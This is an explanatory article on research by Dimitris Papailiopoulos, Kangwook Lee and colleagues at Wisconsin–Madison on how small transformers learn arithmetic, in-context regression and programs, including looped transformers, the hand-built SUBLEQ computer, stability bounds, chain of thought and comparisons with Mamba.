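# Dimitris Papailiopoulos, Kangwook Lee and the Madison research on how transformers learn

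## The people and their experimental method

The machine-learning researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Kangwook Lee were professors at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when they studied how transformers learn. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Most of the transformers in these studies are much smaller, often with around ten million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network), and the problems are artificial, such as adding two numbers or fitting a line to points. Papailiopoulos and Lee worked with Robert Nowak, Samet Oymak and a changing group of doctoral students, and published most of the papers between 2023 and 2025.

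The group works at a small scale to keep its experiments controlled. Large language models learn basic arithmetic from text, although they aren't explicitly trained to do it, and researchers would like to know what causes this. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a set of slides by the doctoral student Nayoung Lee, attributes the difficulty of finding out to too much data, too many models and too many parameters. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues therefore chose addition, the simplest task they could think of, and then "ablated" the training, which means they changed or removed one ingredient at a time and measured the effect.

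### Transformers and in-context learning

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant each earlier position in the sequence is to the current one and mixes in information from those positions accordingly. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

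Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities. Given the characters "1+2=", the correct next character is "3". If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.1, its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Over many examples, training shifts the weights slightly each time in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called next-token prediction, and it is an odd way to teach arithmetic, because the objective only rewards predicting the character "3" and doesn't represent it as a sum.

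A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so everything it can do comes from the data the researcher chose. A pretrained model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, was trained on a vast amount of text before the experiment begins.

In-context learning happens after training, with the weights fixed. If a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and ends with "chien", the model continues with "dog". It seems to have learned the task from the examples in the prompt, but it may only have recognised a task that appeared many times in its training data. That possibility is very hard to rule out with ordinary text.

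### From distributed computing to transformers

Papailiopoulos and Lee came to this subject from coding theory, the study of how to add redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair errors and losses. Papailiopoulos earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, then did two years of postdoctoral research at Berkeley with Ben Recht and Kannan Ramchandran, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's profile *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*. Lee was one of Ramchandran's doctoral students at the time. He finished in 2016, according to his IEEE Information Theory Society biography, and held research posts at KAIST, a university in South Korea, before joining the Madison faculty in 2019.

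Their best-known early paper together, *Speeding Up Distributed Machine Learning Using Codes* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2015), is about distributed computing rather than language. It addresses stragglers, the slow machines that hold up a computation spread over many. Suppose a master computer has to compute AX, the product of a large matrix A and a matrix X. It splits A into halves, A₁ and A₂, gives one half to each of two workers, and gives a third worker the sum A₁ + A₂. Each worker multiplies what it holds by X. The master can then recover AX from any two of the results. If the second worker is slow, the master subtracts A₁X from (A₁ + A₂)X to get A₂X without waiting.

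Kangwook Lee and colleagues proved that when the running times of n workers have an exponential tail, the best such code speeds up the multiplication by a factor that grows like log n. Intuitively, the slowest worker takes on average about log n times as long as a typical one, but a master that needs only a fixed fraction of the answers never has to wait for the slowest. The work appeared first at a NIPS workshop in 2015 and later in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*.

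Some of this background shows in later work. In his dissertation on in-context learning, Kangwook Lee's doctoral student Ziqian Lin also treated a language model as a noisy communication channel and tested "coded prompts" that ask for predictions on several samples at once.

"The Madison group" is an informal description. The formal body is the MLOPT Research Group, short for machine learning and optimization, whose page on Kangwook Lee still lists him under his former title, assistant professor. Papailiopoulos and Kangwook Lee jointly advised Nayoung Lee, first author of the main arithmetic papers. They and Nowak advised Liu Yang, and Nowak also co-wrote her papers on looped transformers (which apply the same block of layers repeatedly) and on task vectors (internal activations that encode which task a prompt defines). A third Lee, Jason D. Lee, is a frequent co-author.

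Angeliki Giannou's main contribution is theoretical. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it would run programs. Her list of papers, *Angeliki Giannou*, also includes a study with Oymak of chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Oymak also co-authored a comparison of transformers with Mamba, a model that carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of using attention, and later work on problems longer than any in training. Zheyang Xiong was first author of a 2025 paper on how language models carry out several in-context tasks at once, with Oymak, Kangwook Lee and Papailiopoulos among the co-authors.

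Both founders have since moved towards industry. Microsoft Research's profile *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him as a principal researcher in its AI Frontiers lab. He kept his associate professorship at Madison and was on leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026. Kangwook Lee had led AI research at KRAFTON, the South Korean company behind the game PUBG, since 2022. In February 2026 KRAFTON made him its first Chief AI Officer, and he gave up his tenured post in Madison to work for the company full time. He is also chief technology officer of Ludo Robotics, a new company founded by KRAFTON, as CDO Magazine's *Krafton Announces Kang-wook Lee as Chief AI Officer* (2026) reported. He still held the KRAFTON post on October 8, 2026, when 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤, 서울대와 게임·로봇 분야 AI 공동연구 착수*, reported that the company and Seoul National University were starting a joint research programme.

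Lin completed his doctorate in 2025. According to their web pages, Nayoung Lee and Yang were still doctoral candidates in spring 2026.

Papailiopoulos continued the small-model work less formally in 2026, when he asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened the problem to the public, and other people soon produced much smaller ones.

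### The steps of an experiment

A typical study from the group follows the steps below, though few of the papers include every step, and Giannou set the weights by hand instead of training them.

1. Choose a task whose correct answers a short program can compute. Nobody then has to label data or argue about what counts as right.
2. Generate the training examples. The researcher decides how many there are, how hard they are and in what form the model receives them, and can hold back whole kinds of problem for the test.
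3. Train a small transformer from scratch. For addition, Nayoung Lee and colleagues used NanoGPT, a model with six layers and about ten million parameters that reads one character at a time.
4. Change one factor, train again and compare. In the addition work that factor might be the order in which the digits of the answer appear.
5. Set the results beside a known algorithm or theorem. The addition experiments have a counterpart in matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from some of its entries, and the theory accounts for part of what the models do and misses another part.
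6. Repeat the test on a pretrained model. The addition study went on to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The fifth step separates this method from ordinary benchmarking. A score of 90% on a test gives little idea of how a model reached its answers. If the model makes the same pattern of errors as a known algorithm, that algorithm is at least a candidate explanation.

### Linear regression inside a prompt

The group adopted its basic experiment for in-context learning from researchers at Stanford. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) replaced the words in the prompt with numbers. For each prompt they drew a new vector w and random inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computed the outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The prompt consisted of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new input x, and the model had to predict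 w·x without being given w.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose w is (2, −1). The first input, (1, 1), has output 2 − 1 = 1, and the second, (1, 0), has output 2. The new input is (3, 2), so the right answer is 6 − 2 = 4.

Least squares, the standard method for this problem, finds the vector ŵ that minimises the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ)² over the examples. Here every error can be zero. The first example requires the two entries of ŵ to add up to 1, and the second requires the first entry to be 2, so ŵ = (2, −1) and the prediction is 4. With only the first example, infinitely many vectors fit, and the usual convention is to take the shortest, (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 2.5.

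Cruder methods give different predictions. Copying the output of the nearest example predicts 1, while averaging the products yᵢxᵢ gives the estimate (1.5, 0.5) and a prediction of 5.5. A model's errors over many prompts are therefore evidence of which method it resembles.

Garg and colleagues worked in 20 dimensions and drew every entry of w and of the inputs from a standard normal distribution. Their transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, and scored its prediction after every example in the prompt so that it would learn to predict from short prompts as well as long ones. They started with easier functions, which greatly sped up training.

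After k examples, with k below 20, the prompt gives no information about w in 20 − k directions, and the best guess along each is zero. The expected squared error of least squares, divided by the dimension, is therefore 1 − k/20, which is one half after ten examples and zero after twenty. The transformer's error stayed close to this curve throughout, at 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Nearest neighbours and the averaging rule did far worse.

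Two results from Garg and colleagues are strong evidence that the model computes something from the examples instead of looking up an answer memorised in training. The model was trained on 32 million different vectors w. They calculated that always picking the best of these would give an expected error of around 0.2, hundreds of times what they measured. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, where picking the best one would give an error of about 0.5, and its error was similar to the first model's.

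The skill also persisted despite some changes to the prompts, such as noise in the example outputs or a new input from a different region of space than the examples. Doubling the size of the new input reduced accuracy only a little, and accuracy fell slowly beyond that. The same method worked for small neural networks and for decision trees, where the standard tree-learning algorithms did poorly on the same prompts.

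The Madison researchers kept this set-up but changed the model. They tested looped transformers and Mamba, and compared each with least squares on the same data.

### Whether small models resemble large ones

These experiments do not show that GPT-4 does least squares. The standing objection to the method is that a small model may not resemble a large one, and the two differ in training as well as size. The regression model trained only on regression prompts, and its loss measured exactly the skill that the experimenters later tested. A language model trains on text, where in-context learning is a by-product, and it could well learn the ability in a different way.

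In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Synthetic and Controllable Datasets*, Lin (2025), a member of the group, made the more specific criticism that the usual synthetic prompt contains only input–output pairs, whereas people generally also tell a language model what they want. He put a list of candidate rules before the examples to serve as an instruction. This raised accuracy considerably, especially when the model had few examples.

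How much the objection matters depends on the claim. One small transformer that learns regression from data is enough to show that transformers can do so. A claim about why large models behave as they do needs the sixth step, which Lin took with GPT-4. His mathematical analysis distinguished two things a model can do with examples: recall a task it already knows, or learn the one in the prompt. He gave GPT-4 sums with an unfamiliar symbol in place of the plus sign and answers that were each one too high. Its errors, measured against ordinary addition, fell as the number of examples increased to two and then rose, as expected if the model first recalls addition and later learns the altered rule. This supports the small-scale theory, but it is weaker evidence than the small models provide, because Lin could not retrain GPT-4 on different data to see whether the pattern would disappear.

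## Looped transformers: running an algorithm by repeating the same layers

A standard transformer passes its input through each layer once, so a model with 12 layers has 12 steps to work out an answer. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input, so it can take as many steps as a problem needs without extra weights. This suits algorithms that repeat a short routine, such as long division.

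The idea of repeating the same layers is older than the Madison papers. Dehghani and colleagues introduced it in *Universal Transformers* (2018), which Giannou and colleagues cited among earlier experiments with recursion. The Madison researchers proved that a looped transformer can run arbitrary programs, and later developed a way to train one on data-fitting problems.

### A computer made of attention

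Giannou and colleagues built their computer from the ordinary parts of a transformer and chose every weight by hand. The input is a table of numbers in which each column is one position in the sequence. The first few columns are a scratchpad for calculations. The next group is the memory, with one integer per column, and the rest hold the program, with one instruction per column. The scratchpad also contains a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.

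One pass through the layers carries out one instruction and produces an updated table of the same size, which becomes the input to the next pass. The program is part of the input, so the same weights can run any program that fits in the table.

To read from memory, attention must select a single column. Each column stores its own number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. In a table with columns numbered 0 to 7, column 5 (101 in binary) has the address (+1, −1, +1). Attention compares two addresses by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A pointer to column 5 scores 3 against column 5, 1 against column 4, whose address is (+1, −1, −1), and −3 against column 2. Attention then weights each column by e raised to the power of λ times its score, so a larger λ concentrates more of the weight on the highest-scoring column. With λ at 10, column 5 gets about 485 million times the weight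 of column 4.

The scratchpad column holding the pointer matches itself and column 5 equally well, so it receives the average of its own old contents and those of column 5. The small network at that position doubles the average and subtracts the old contents, leaving a copy of column 5. Writing to memory works the same way in the other direction. Each read and write adds a tiny error because the other columns never get a weight of exactly zero. A later layer rounds the entries back to exact values before the errors build up.

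### A program, pass by pass

The computer's only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next instruction. This single instruction is enough to express any program, given unlimited memory.

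Suppose memory cell A holds 3, B holds 5 and Z holds 0. The following program subtracts 3 from B until B is no longer positive.

1. SUBLEQ(A, B, 3)
2. SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 1)
3. An end instruction, which changes nothing and jumps to itself

| Pass | Instruction | Subtraction | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B = 5 − 3 = 2 | 2, because 2 is positive |
| 2 | 2 | Z = 0 − 0 = 0 | 1, because 0 is not positive |
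| 3 | 1 | B = 2 − 3 = −1 | 3, because −1 is not positive |
| 4 | 3 | No change | 3 |

In the ICML version of the paper, each pass goes through ten layers. The first layer copies the current instruction into the scratchpad, and the second fetches the two numbers. Three layers subtract the first number from the second. They flip the first number's bits and add 1, which gives its negative in the usual binary convention, and then add the second number. One layer writes the result to memory, three determine which instruction to run next, and the last does the rounding.

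The loop lets the transformer execute a thousand instructions by applying the same ten layers a thousand times. Without it, longer programs would need more layers. The running time still grows with the number of instructions, and the table has to widen slowly because longer inputs need longer addresses.

Programs that use only subtraction are very long. Giannou and colleagues therefore designed a more flexible instruction, FLEQ, that can apply any of a fixed set of built-in functions, such as matrix multiplication. They used it to write programs for a calculator, for inverting a matrix and for training a small neural network by backpropagation. In the training program, the small network's weights are stored in the memory columns and change from pass to pass, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

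### Layer counts and the Loom computer

Later papers give different layer counts for the construction, partly because the count for SUBLEQ changed between versions and partly because the more complex programs need more layers.

| Construction | Layers |
|---|---|
| SUBLEQ, January 2023 version | 9 |
| SUBLEQ, ICML version | 10 |
| Calculator | 12 |
| Matrix inversion, or training a small network | 13 |
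| Looped network without attention | 23 |
| Loom, with 22 instructions | 8 |

The figure of 23 comes from *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024), which uses no attention. The last row, Turkcan's *Loom* (2026), builds more directly on Giannou's construction, extending it from one instruction to 22 and reducing the number of layers to eight. The *Loom* web page attributes 13 layers to the original SUBLEQ machine, but both versions of the Madison paper use 13 only for the larger programs.

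Loom saves layers by doing the whole subtraction in one layer and turning all other operations into subtractions. To add two numbers, for instance, it subtracts the negative of one from the other. Turkcan also wrote a compiler that translates a subset of the programming language C into Loom's instructions. The default model has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions, and it works with eight-bit integers. It can play Snake, using about 84 passes per frame, and a smaller configuration solves Sudoku puzzles with a 284-instruction program. Loom takes its basic design from Giannou and colleagues, including the hand-set weights and the division into scratchpad, memory and program.

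These results concern what a transformer can represent. The researchers wrote down suitable weights, but the proof gives no reason to think that training on data would find them. In the January 2023 version, Giannou and colleagues speculated that models like GPT-3 may use similar internal subroutines, but they cautioned that their design has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

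### Training the loop

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), Yang, Lee and colleagues trained looped transformers from scratch on the regression prompts of Garg and colleagues, in which a hidden vector w maps each input xᵢ to an output yᵢ.

Gradient descent is a natural way to solve this with a loop. It starts with the estimate w = 0 and repeatedly adds the average of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ over the examples, usually multiplied by a step size. In the earlier problem, the examples were (1, 1) with output 1 and (1, 0) with output 2, and the right answer for the new input (3, 2) was 4. With a step size of 1, the first step gives the estimate (1.5, 0.5) and a prediction of 5.5. The next three predictions are 3.75, 4.25 and about 4.06. Each step needs only multiplication and addition, whereas solving the problem directly requires inverting a matrix, which is harder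 for a transformer to learn.

Every step of gradient descent also uses the examples again. Yang and colleagues gave their model the same access by adding the prompt back in at each pass:

Yₜ₊₁ = M(Yₜ + P)

Here P is the prompt, M is the transformer block and Yₜ is its output after t passes, starting from Y₀ = 0. When the loop received P only on the first pass, the error grew quickly once it ran for more passes than in training.

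During training, they ran the loop b times and computed the loss by averaging the squared error over the last T passes and over prompts of every length. For linear regression they chose b = 20 and T = 15. Using only the last T passes saves memory, since training doesn't have to keep track of every pass. It also means that a model scores well only if it reaches a good answer and then stays there.

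The looped model had one layer and 0.79 million parameters, against 12 layers and 9.48 million for the standard transformer. On linear regression in 20 dimensions, it matched the standard model and came close to least squares. It also matched the standard model on decision trees and small neural networks, though the trees needed 70 passes in training and the networks only 12.

The looped model did better than the standard one on sparse regression, where only three of the 20 entries of w are nonzero. After 40 examples its squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the standard transformer. Lasso, a conventional method designed for sparse problems, reached 0.0001, but the looped model did better than Lasso with fewer than ten examples. Yang and colleagues conjecture that sharing weights biases the model towards simple solutions.

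Looping reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. Twenty passes through one layer take more computation than one pass through 12 layers, and a looped model trained with only 12 passes did not match the standard transformer. A looped model needed roughly 20 passes to match a standard model with eight layers.

When trained with enough passes, the looped model could run for more passes at test time without its answer getting worse, as a convergent algorithm should. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate small network to read the least-squares solution from the model's internal activations, and its accuracy improved with each pass. In the standard transformer, accuracy peaked around the tenth layer.

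This is good evidence that the looped model uses an iterative method, but not that the method is general. The error levelled off above zero. The looped model did better than the standard one when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, but worse when all the inputs were three times as large. Yang and colleagues concluded that the looped model emulates an algorithm only on the kind of data it was trained on.

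### Newton's method and longer inputs

Newton's method usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. To find 1/a without dividing, for example, Newton's method replaces a guess x with x(2 − ax). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two are 0.24 and 0.2496. The relative error falls from 20% to 4% and then to 0.16%, because each step squares it. The same formula inverts matrices, and Giannou and colleagues had already written it as a program for their looped computer.

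Other researchers (Fu and colleagues, 2023) had shown that transformers can implement Newton's method for linear regression. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024), Giannou, Yang and colleagues extended this to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. This result, too, is about what a transformer can do with suitable weights.

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Fan and colleagues, including Kangwook Lee, instead used the loop to help transformers handle longer inputs. Adding two long numbers takes more steps than adding two short ones, but a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for both. The researchers trained looped transformers on tasks with a known step-by-step solution, such as addition, and varied the number of passes with the length of the input. The models then handled inputs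 considerably longer than any they had trained on. The method requires knowing roughly how many steps a task takes.

### What a trained loop computes

Yang and colleagues had experimental evidence of what their model had learned, but no proof. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, cited both Madison papers and asked whether training provably leads to an iterative algorithm. To make the mathematics tractable, they studied a much simpler model with a single attention layer and no softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. They also fixed most entries in the weight matrices, so the model mainly had to learn one matrix, A.

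Each pass of this model can perform the following update:

w ← w + A × (average of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ)

This is preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner, a matrix A, acts as the step size but can stretch some directions more than others. The covariance matrix of the examples in a prompt describes how widely they spread in each direction. If A were the inverse of that matrix, a single step would give the exact answer. But A has to be the same for every prompt, and the examples differ. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the best A is close to the inverse of the average covariance, so the first step removes most of the error and later steps reduce the rest.

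They also proved that training approaches this solution, at least for idealised training with infinitely small steps and unlimited data, and for inputs spread equally in all directions. The SUBLEQ construction could not show what a model learns through training.

However, the theorem on the best A requires the number of examples in a prompt to grow at least 16-fold with each extra pass. For inputs in ten dimensions and only two passes, it requires about 655 million examples per prompt. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, though, A ended up close to the predicted matrix even when a prompt had fewer examples than dimensions. Models trained with two or five passes also kept improving when the loop ran longer.

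Others have since proved stronger results. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a linear looped transformer can carry out many steps of gradient descent without needing so many examples, provided the examples are well-conditioned, meaning they cover all directions fairly evenly. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that the error Gatmiry and colleagues could guarantee for many steps is worse than the error a single step achieves. It proves a stronger guarantee, under which two or more passes beat one.

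In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) found that the best A in two dimensions with two passes depends on the number of examples in the prompt. With fewer than 15, it only scales each step. With 15 or more, it also rotates the step slightly, so the model performs a slight variation on standard gradient descent.

### Depth and varied tasks

All the prompts in that first analysis came from one distribution. In a second paper, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) let the variance of the inputs differ from prompt to prompt and asked how many layers a model then needs. They measured this variety by κ, the ratio of the largest allowed variance to the smallest.

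If each layer has the restricted form that performs gradient descent, the number of layers has to grow like √κ. When κ is 100, for example, a ten-layer model is off by at least half the correct value on some problem. Without the restriction, a model needs only about log κ layers, and a looped transformer that runs Newton's method can solve the problem with that many.

A standard transformer can reach the same accuracy, but may be fragile. Gatmiry and colleagues constructed a case in which a standard model reaches the lowest possible training loss, but its error grows exponentially with depth when the test data differ slightly from the training data. Because every layer has its own weights, the model can fit the particular spreads in its training data and fail on spreads in between. A looped model has only one set of weights to adjust, so it can't overfit in this way. In experiments with ten-dimensional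 inputs, the looped model was more robust.

The guarantee for looped models concerns the best possible weights and doesn't show that training reaches them. It also assumes linear attention, noise-free data, and training prompts that include enough examples with a large spread. Most importantly, it covers only test inputs whose spread falls within the range seen in training.

This last condition helps explain the failure that Yang and colleagues saw on larger inputs. Tripling the inputs multiplies their variance by nine, which also makes gradient descent with a fixed step size break down, because every step overshoots. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that their model had not learned something like gradient descent. It does show that the model had not learned to adjust its step size to the data.

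### Looped language models

Since 2025, researchers have trained looped transformers on ordinary text at a much larger scale. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, describes Ouro, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and goes through its layers four times. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and uses 32 passes. Both models repeat a block of several layers, as the SUBLEQ computer does, but this is weak evidence that it influenced them because *Universal Transformers* had already used such a loop.

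In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised an objection to most of this work that applies equally to the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Looping a model four times means training it takes about four times as much compute. Ouro's larger version, which has 2.6 billion parameters, should therefore be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion. In comparisons that account for this extra compute, looped models have usually performed worse.

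Their own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for any given token. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack. Gao and colleagues compared it with a standard model of 30 billion parameters that took the same time per training step. On average across eight benchmarks, Loopie was behind at first, overtook the standard model after about 600 billion training tokens and was still ahead at 800 billion.

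The two models took the same time to train, but the researchers estimate that Loopie does about 42% more calculation per token in its main layers. It makes up the time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory and lets the hardware process larger batches. The result is useful to anyone paying for computer time, but it doesn't show that looping gets more out of each calculation. The benefit shrank quickly with further repetition, so Loopie uses only two passes, while Yang and colleagues used between 12 and 70.

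Gao and colleagues cite the papers by Giannou, Yang and Fan as evidence that looped transformers are good at in-context learning and can run gradient descent with few parameters. They credit the architecture itself to *Universal Transformers*, and most of Loopie's design follows Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. The Madison work gave them a reason to expect looping to help, but little of their method. It influenced Loom and the theory of Gatmiry and colleagues much more directly, since both start from the Madison constructions and experiments.

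## What models learn from examples in the prompt

A transformer without a loop can also behave like a learning algorithm, since it takes in examples and produces a rule for predicting new outputs. In *Transformers as Algorithms*, Li, Ildiz, Papailiopoulos and Oymak (2023) used this description to work out how much training a model needs before it learns reliably from a prompt.

In their account, the examples in a prompt are a dataset, and the transformer with its weights fixed is an algorithm that turns the dataset into a prediction rule. Training the weights is a search for a good algorithm, and the best one depends on the tasks. For example, if each output is w times its input and a prompt contains a single example with input 1 and output 2, least squares estimates w as 2. But if the outputs are noisy, and both the noise and w have mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is 1, because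 part of the output is probably noise. Ridge regression makes this correction. When Li and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy prompts, its errors matched those of well-tuned ridge regression and were lower than those of least squares.

### Stability and the generalization bound

An algorithm is stable if no single example has much influence on its predictions. The average of m numbers between 0 and 1, for instance, moves by at most 1/m when one of them changes. Li and colleagues similarly required that replacing one of the m examples change the transformer's expected error by at most K/m, for some constant K.

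They proved that a transformer meets this condition if its weights are not too large. For a model with D layers, replacing one example moves the output by at most

2/(2m − 1) × ((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D

where Γ limits how strongly attention can concentrate on one position. The limit shrinks as the prompt gets longer but grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues did not consider this prohibitive, since models like GPT-2 have at most 48 layers. But with Γ at 1 and only 12 layers, the second factor is already about 670 million, so the formula gives no useful limit for a prompt of 40 examples.

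The experimental evidence for stability is better. When the researchers replaced one example with another whose output had the wrong sign, the replacement did less damage in longer prompts. Their prompts were too short to show whether the damage shrinks as fast as 1/m.

Stability matters because the first example in a prompt affects every later prediction, so the predictions are not independent evidence of how good the algorithm is. If each example has only a small influence, they are still nearly as informative as independent ones. For a model trained on T tasks with n examples each, this leads to the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ for any positive ε:

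excess error ≤ 4Lε + 2(1 + K log n) × √(log(N/δ) / (cnT))

The excess error is how much worse the trained model does than the best algorithm its architecture can represent, measured on new prompts from the training tasks. L measures how quickly the loss changes with the prediction, K is the stability constant, and c is a constant. N, which measures the variety of available algorithms, is the smallest number of them such that every other one is within a distance ε of one of them. Its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Ignoring K and the logarithms, the excess error therefore scales as √(weights/(nT)), so quadrupling either the number of tasks or the number of examples per task would halve it.

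### The number and variety of training tasks

This bound covers only tasks from training. To study new ones, Li and colleagues trained transformers on regression in d = 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, using between d² and 5d² different task vectors w and an unlimited supply of prompts for each. The error on new tasks depended almost entirely on n/d and T/d², where n is the number of examples per prompt and T is the number of training tasks. Doubling the dimension therefore required doubling n and quadrupling T to keep the error about the same. Model size hardly mattered. In five dimensions, models with 0.15 million and 9.5 million parameters had similar errors.

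However, training used tasks inefficiently. A procedure built for linear problems only has to estimate how the task vectors vary. In 20 dimensions, 60 tasks were enough for that, while the transformers trained on 400 to 2,000.

Later work qualifies the claim that models can learn new tasks. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that a single layer of linear attention can learn new tasks that are combinations of the directions seen in training, but not tasks outside their span. If some training tasks depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and the rest only on inputs 2 and 3, the model can learn a task that depends on inputs 1 and 3, but not one that depends on input 4. Li and colleagues drew their task vectors from all directions, so their main experiments could not reveal this limit.

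Covering the span is not always enough, either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on only 20 tasks in five dimensions. Twenty random vectors almost certainly span a five-dimensional space, yet the model did worse on new tasks that were further from the nearest training task. The theorem by Kwon and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes a continuous supply of tasks.

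Task variety also speeds up training. The loss in these experiments often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Kwon and colleagues showed that, in their theoretical model, most of the flat period is spent learning the directions that the tasks share. Mixing overlapping task families shortened the flat period, both in the theory and in a GPT-2 model.

Instructions can greatly reduce the variety needed in training. In *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025) used lists of candidate rules as instructions and found that training on a few dozen different lists was enough for near-perfect results on new ones. Their rules only assigned 0 or 1 to a small set of inputs, though, so this is an easier problem than regression.

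### Intermediate steps in the prompt

Some tasks are hard to learn from inputs and outputs alone. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, studied one such task, in which each prompt contains examples from a new two-layer neural network. The network takes an input x with d entries, computes k hidden values sⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x), and then outputs y = v·s. An ordinary prompt shows only x and y for each example. A chain-of-thought prompt also shows s, and the transformer predicts s for the new input before it predicts y.

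A network with d = 10 inputs and k = 8 hidden units has 80 weights in its first layer and eight in its second. An ordinary prompt provides one output number per example from which to infer all 88 weights, and the number of examples needed is at least of the order of kd. If the prompt also shows the hidden values, the problem splits into separate regressions. Each hidden value depends on only ten weights, and the same examples can be used to fit all eight hidden units. The second layer is another regression, with eight weights. The number of examples needed is then of the order of the larger of k and d, so about 10 instead of 80.

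In practice, a six-layer transformer needed about 60 examples when they included the steps. One reason may be that a hidden value is zero for about half of all inputs, and a zero gives little information about the weights. Changing k from 4 to 16 made no difference, while doubling d doubled the number of examples needed. Without the steps, even a 12-layer model failed to reach zero error with 100 examples. That is only slightly more than the 88 unknown weights, but finding the weights is also a hard computation, so a lack of data may not be the only cause.

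The researchers also tried a prompt that showed the steps but required the model to give the final answer directly. The 12-layer model succeeded, but the six-layer model did not. Including the steps in the examples thus reduces the data a model needs, and writing out its own steps lets a shallower model solve the problem.

Li and colleagues explain these results as filtering followed by learning. At each step, attention picks out the parts of the prompt that belong to that step. The model then learns the step from those parts as an ordinary regression problem. They prove that weights exist that make a transformer do this, assuming that one part of the transformer can run gradient descent, as in the looped construction of Giannou and colleagues.

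They also found evidence of filtering in trained models. In a six-step task, they kept the input and output of one step in the examples and replaced everything else with random numbers. The model predicted that step just as accurately.

Part of the benefit in this six-step task came from memorisation, since each step used one of only four fixed matrices. A model that saw all the steps could memorise those four and then identify the chain from a single example. Without the steps, the model had to choose among 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations, and it did no better than least squares.

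### Mamba and MambaFormer

In-context learning does not require attention, whose cost grows with the square of the prompt's length. State-space models, such as Mamba, instead update their fixed-size memory h at each position:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

In Mamba, the matrices A and B also depend on the current input, so the model can store some inputs and ignore others. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba and transformers of similar size from scratch on nine tasks. The largest model had about 90 million parameters.

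| Task | Mamba compared with the transformer |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, sparse regression and two-layer networks | About equal |
| Two-layer networks with intermediate steps | About equal overall, but worse for larger models |
| Regression with 90% identical junk examples | Better |
| Regression with 50% varied junk examples | Worse |
| Decision trees | Worse |
| Sparse parity | Much better |
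| Retrieving vectors | Much worse |

In sparse parity, each input is a list of ten numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to work out which two from the examples. Transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba succeeded. But a transformer with one Mamba block in front of it learned the task almost as efficiently as Mamba, so attention layers don't prevent a model from learning it.

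In the retrieval task, the prompt contained 32 pairs of random vectors, and the model had to return the partner of a given vector. In one configuration, Mamba's mean squared error was 0.15, compared with 0.00000025 for a transformer. Mamba has to store all the pairs in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can use attention to access them directly in the prompt.

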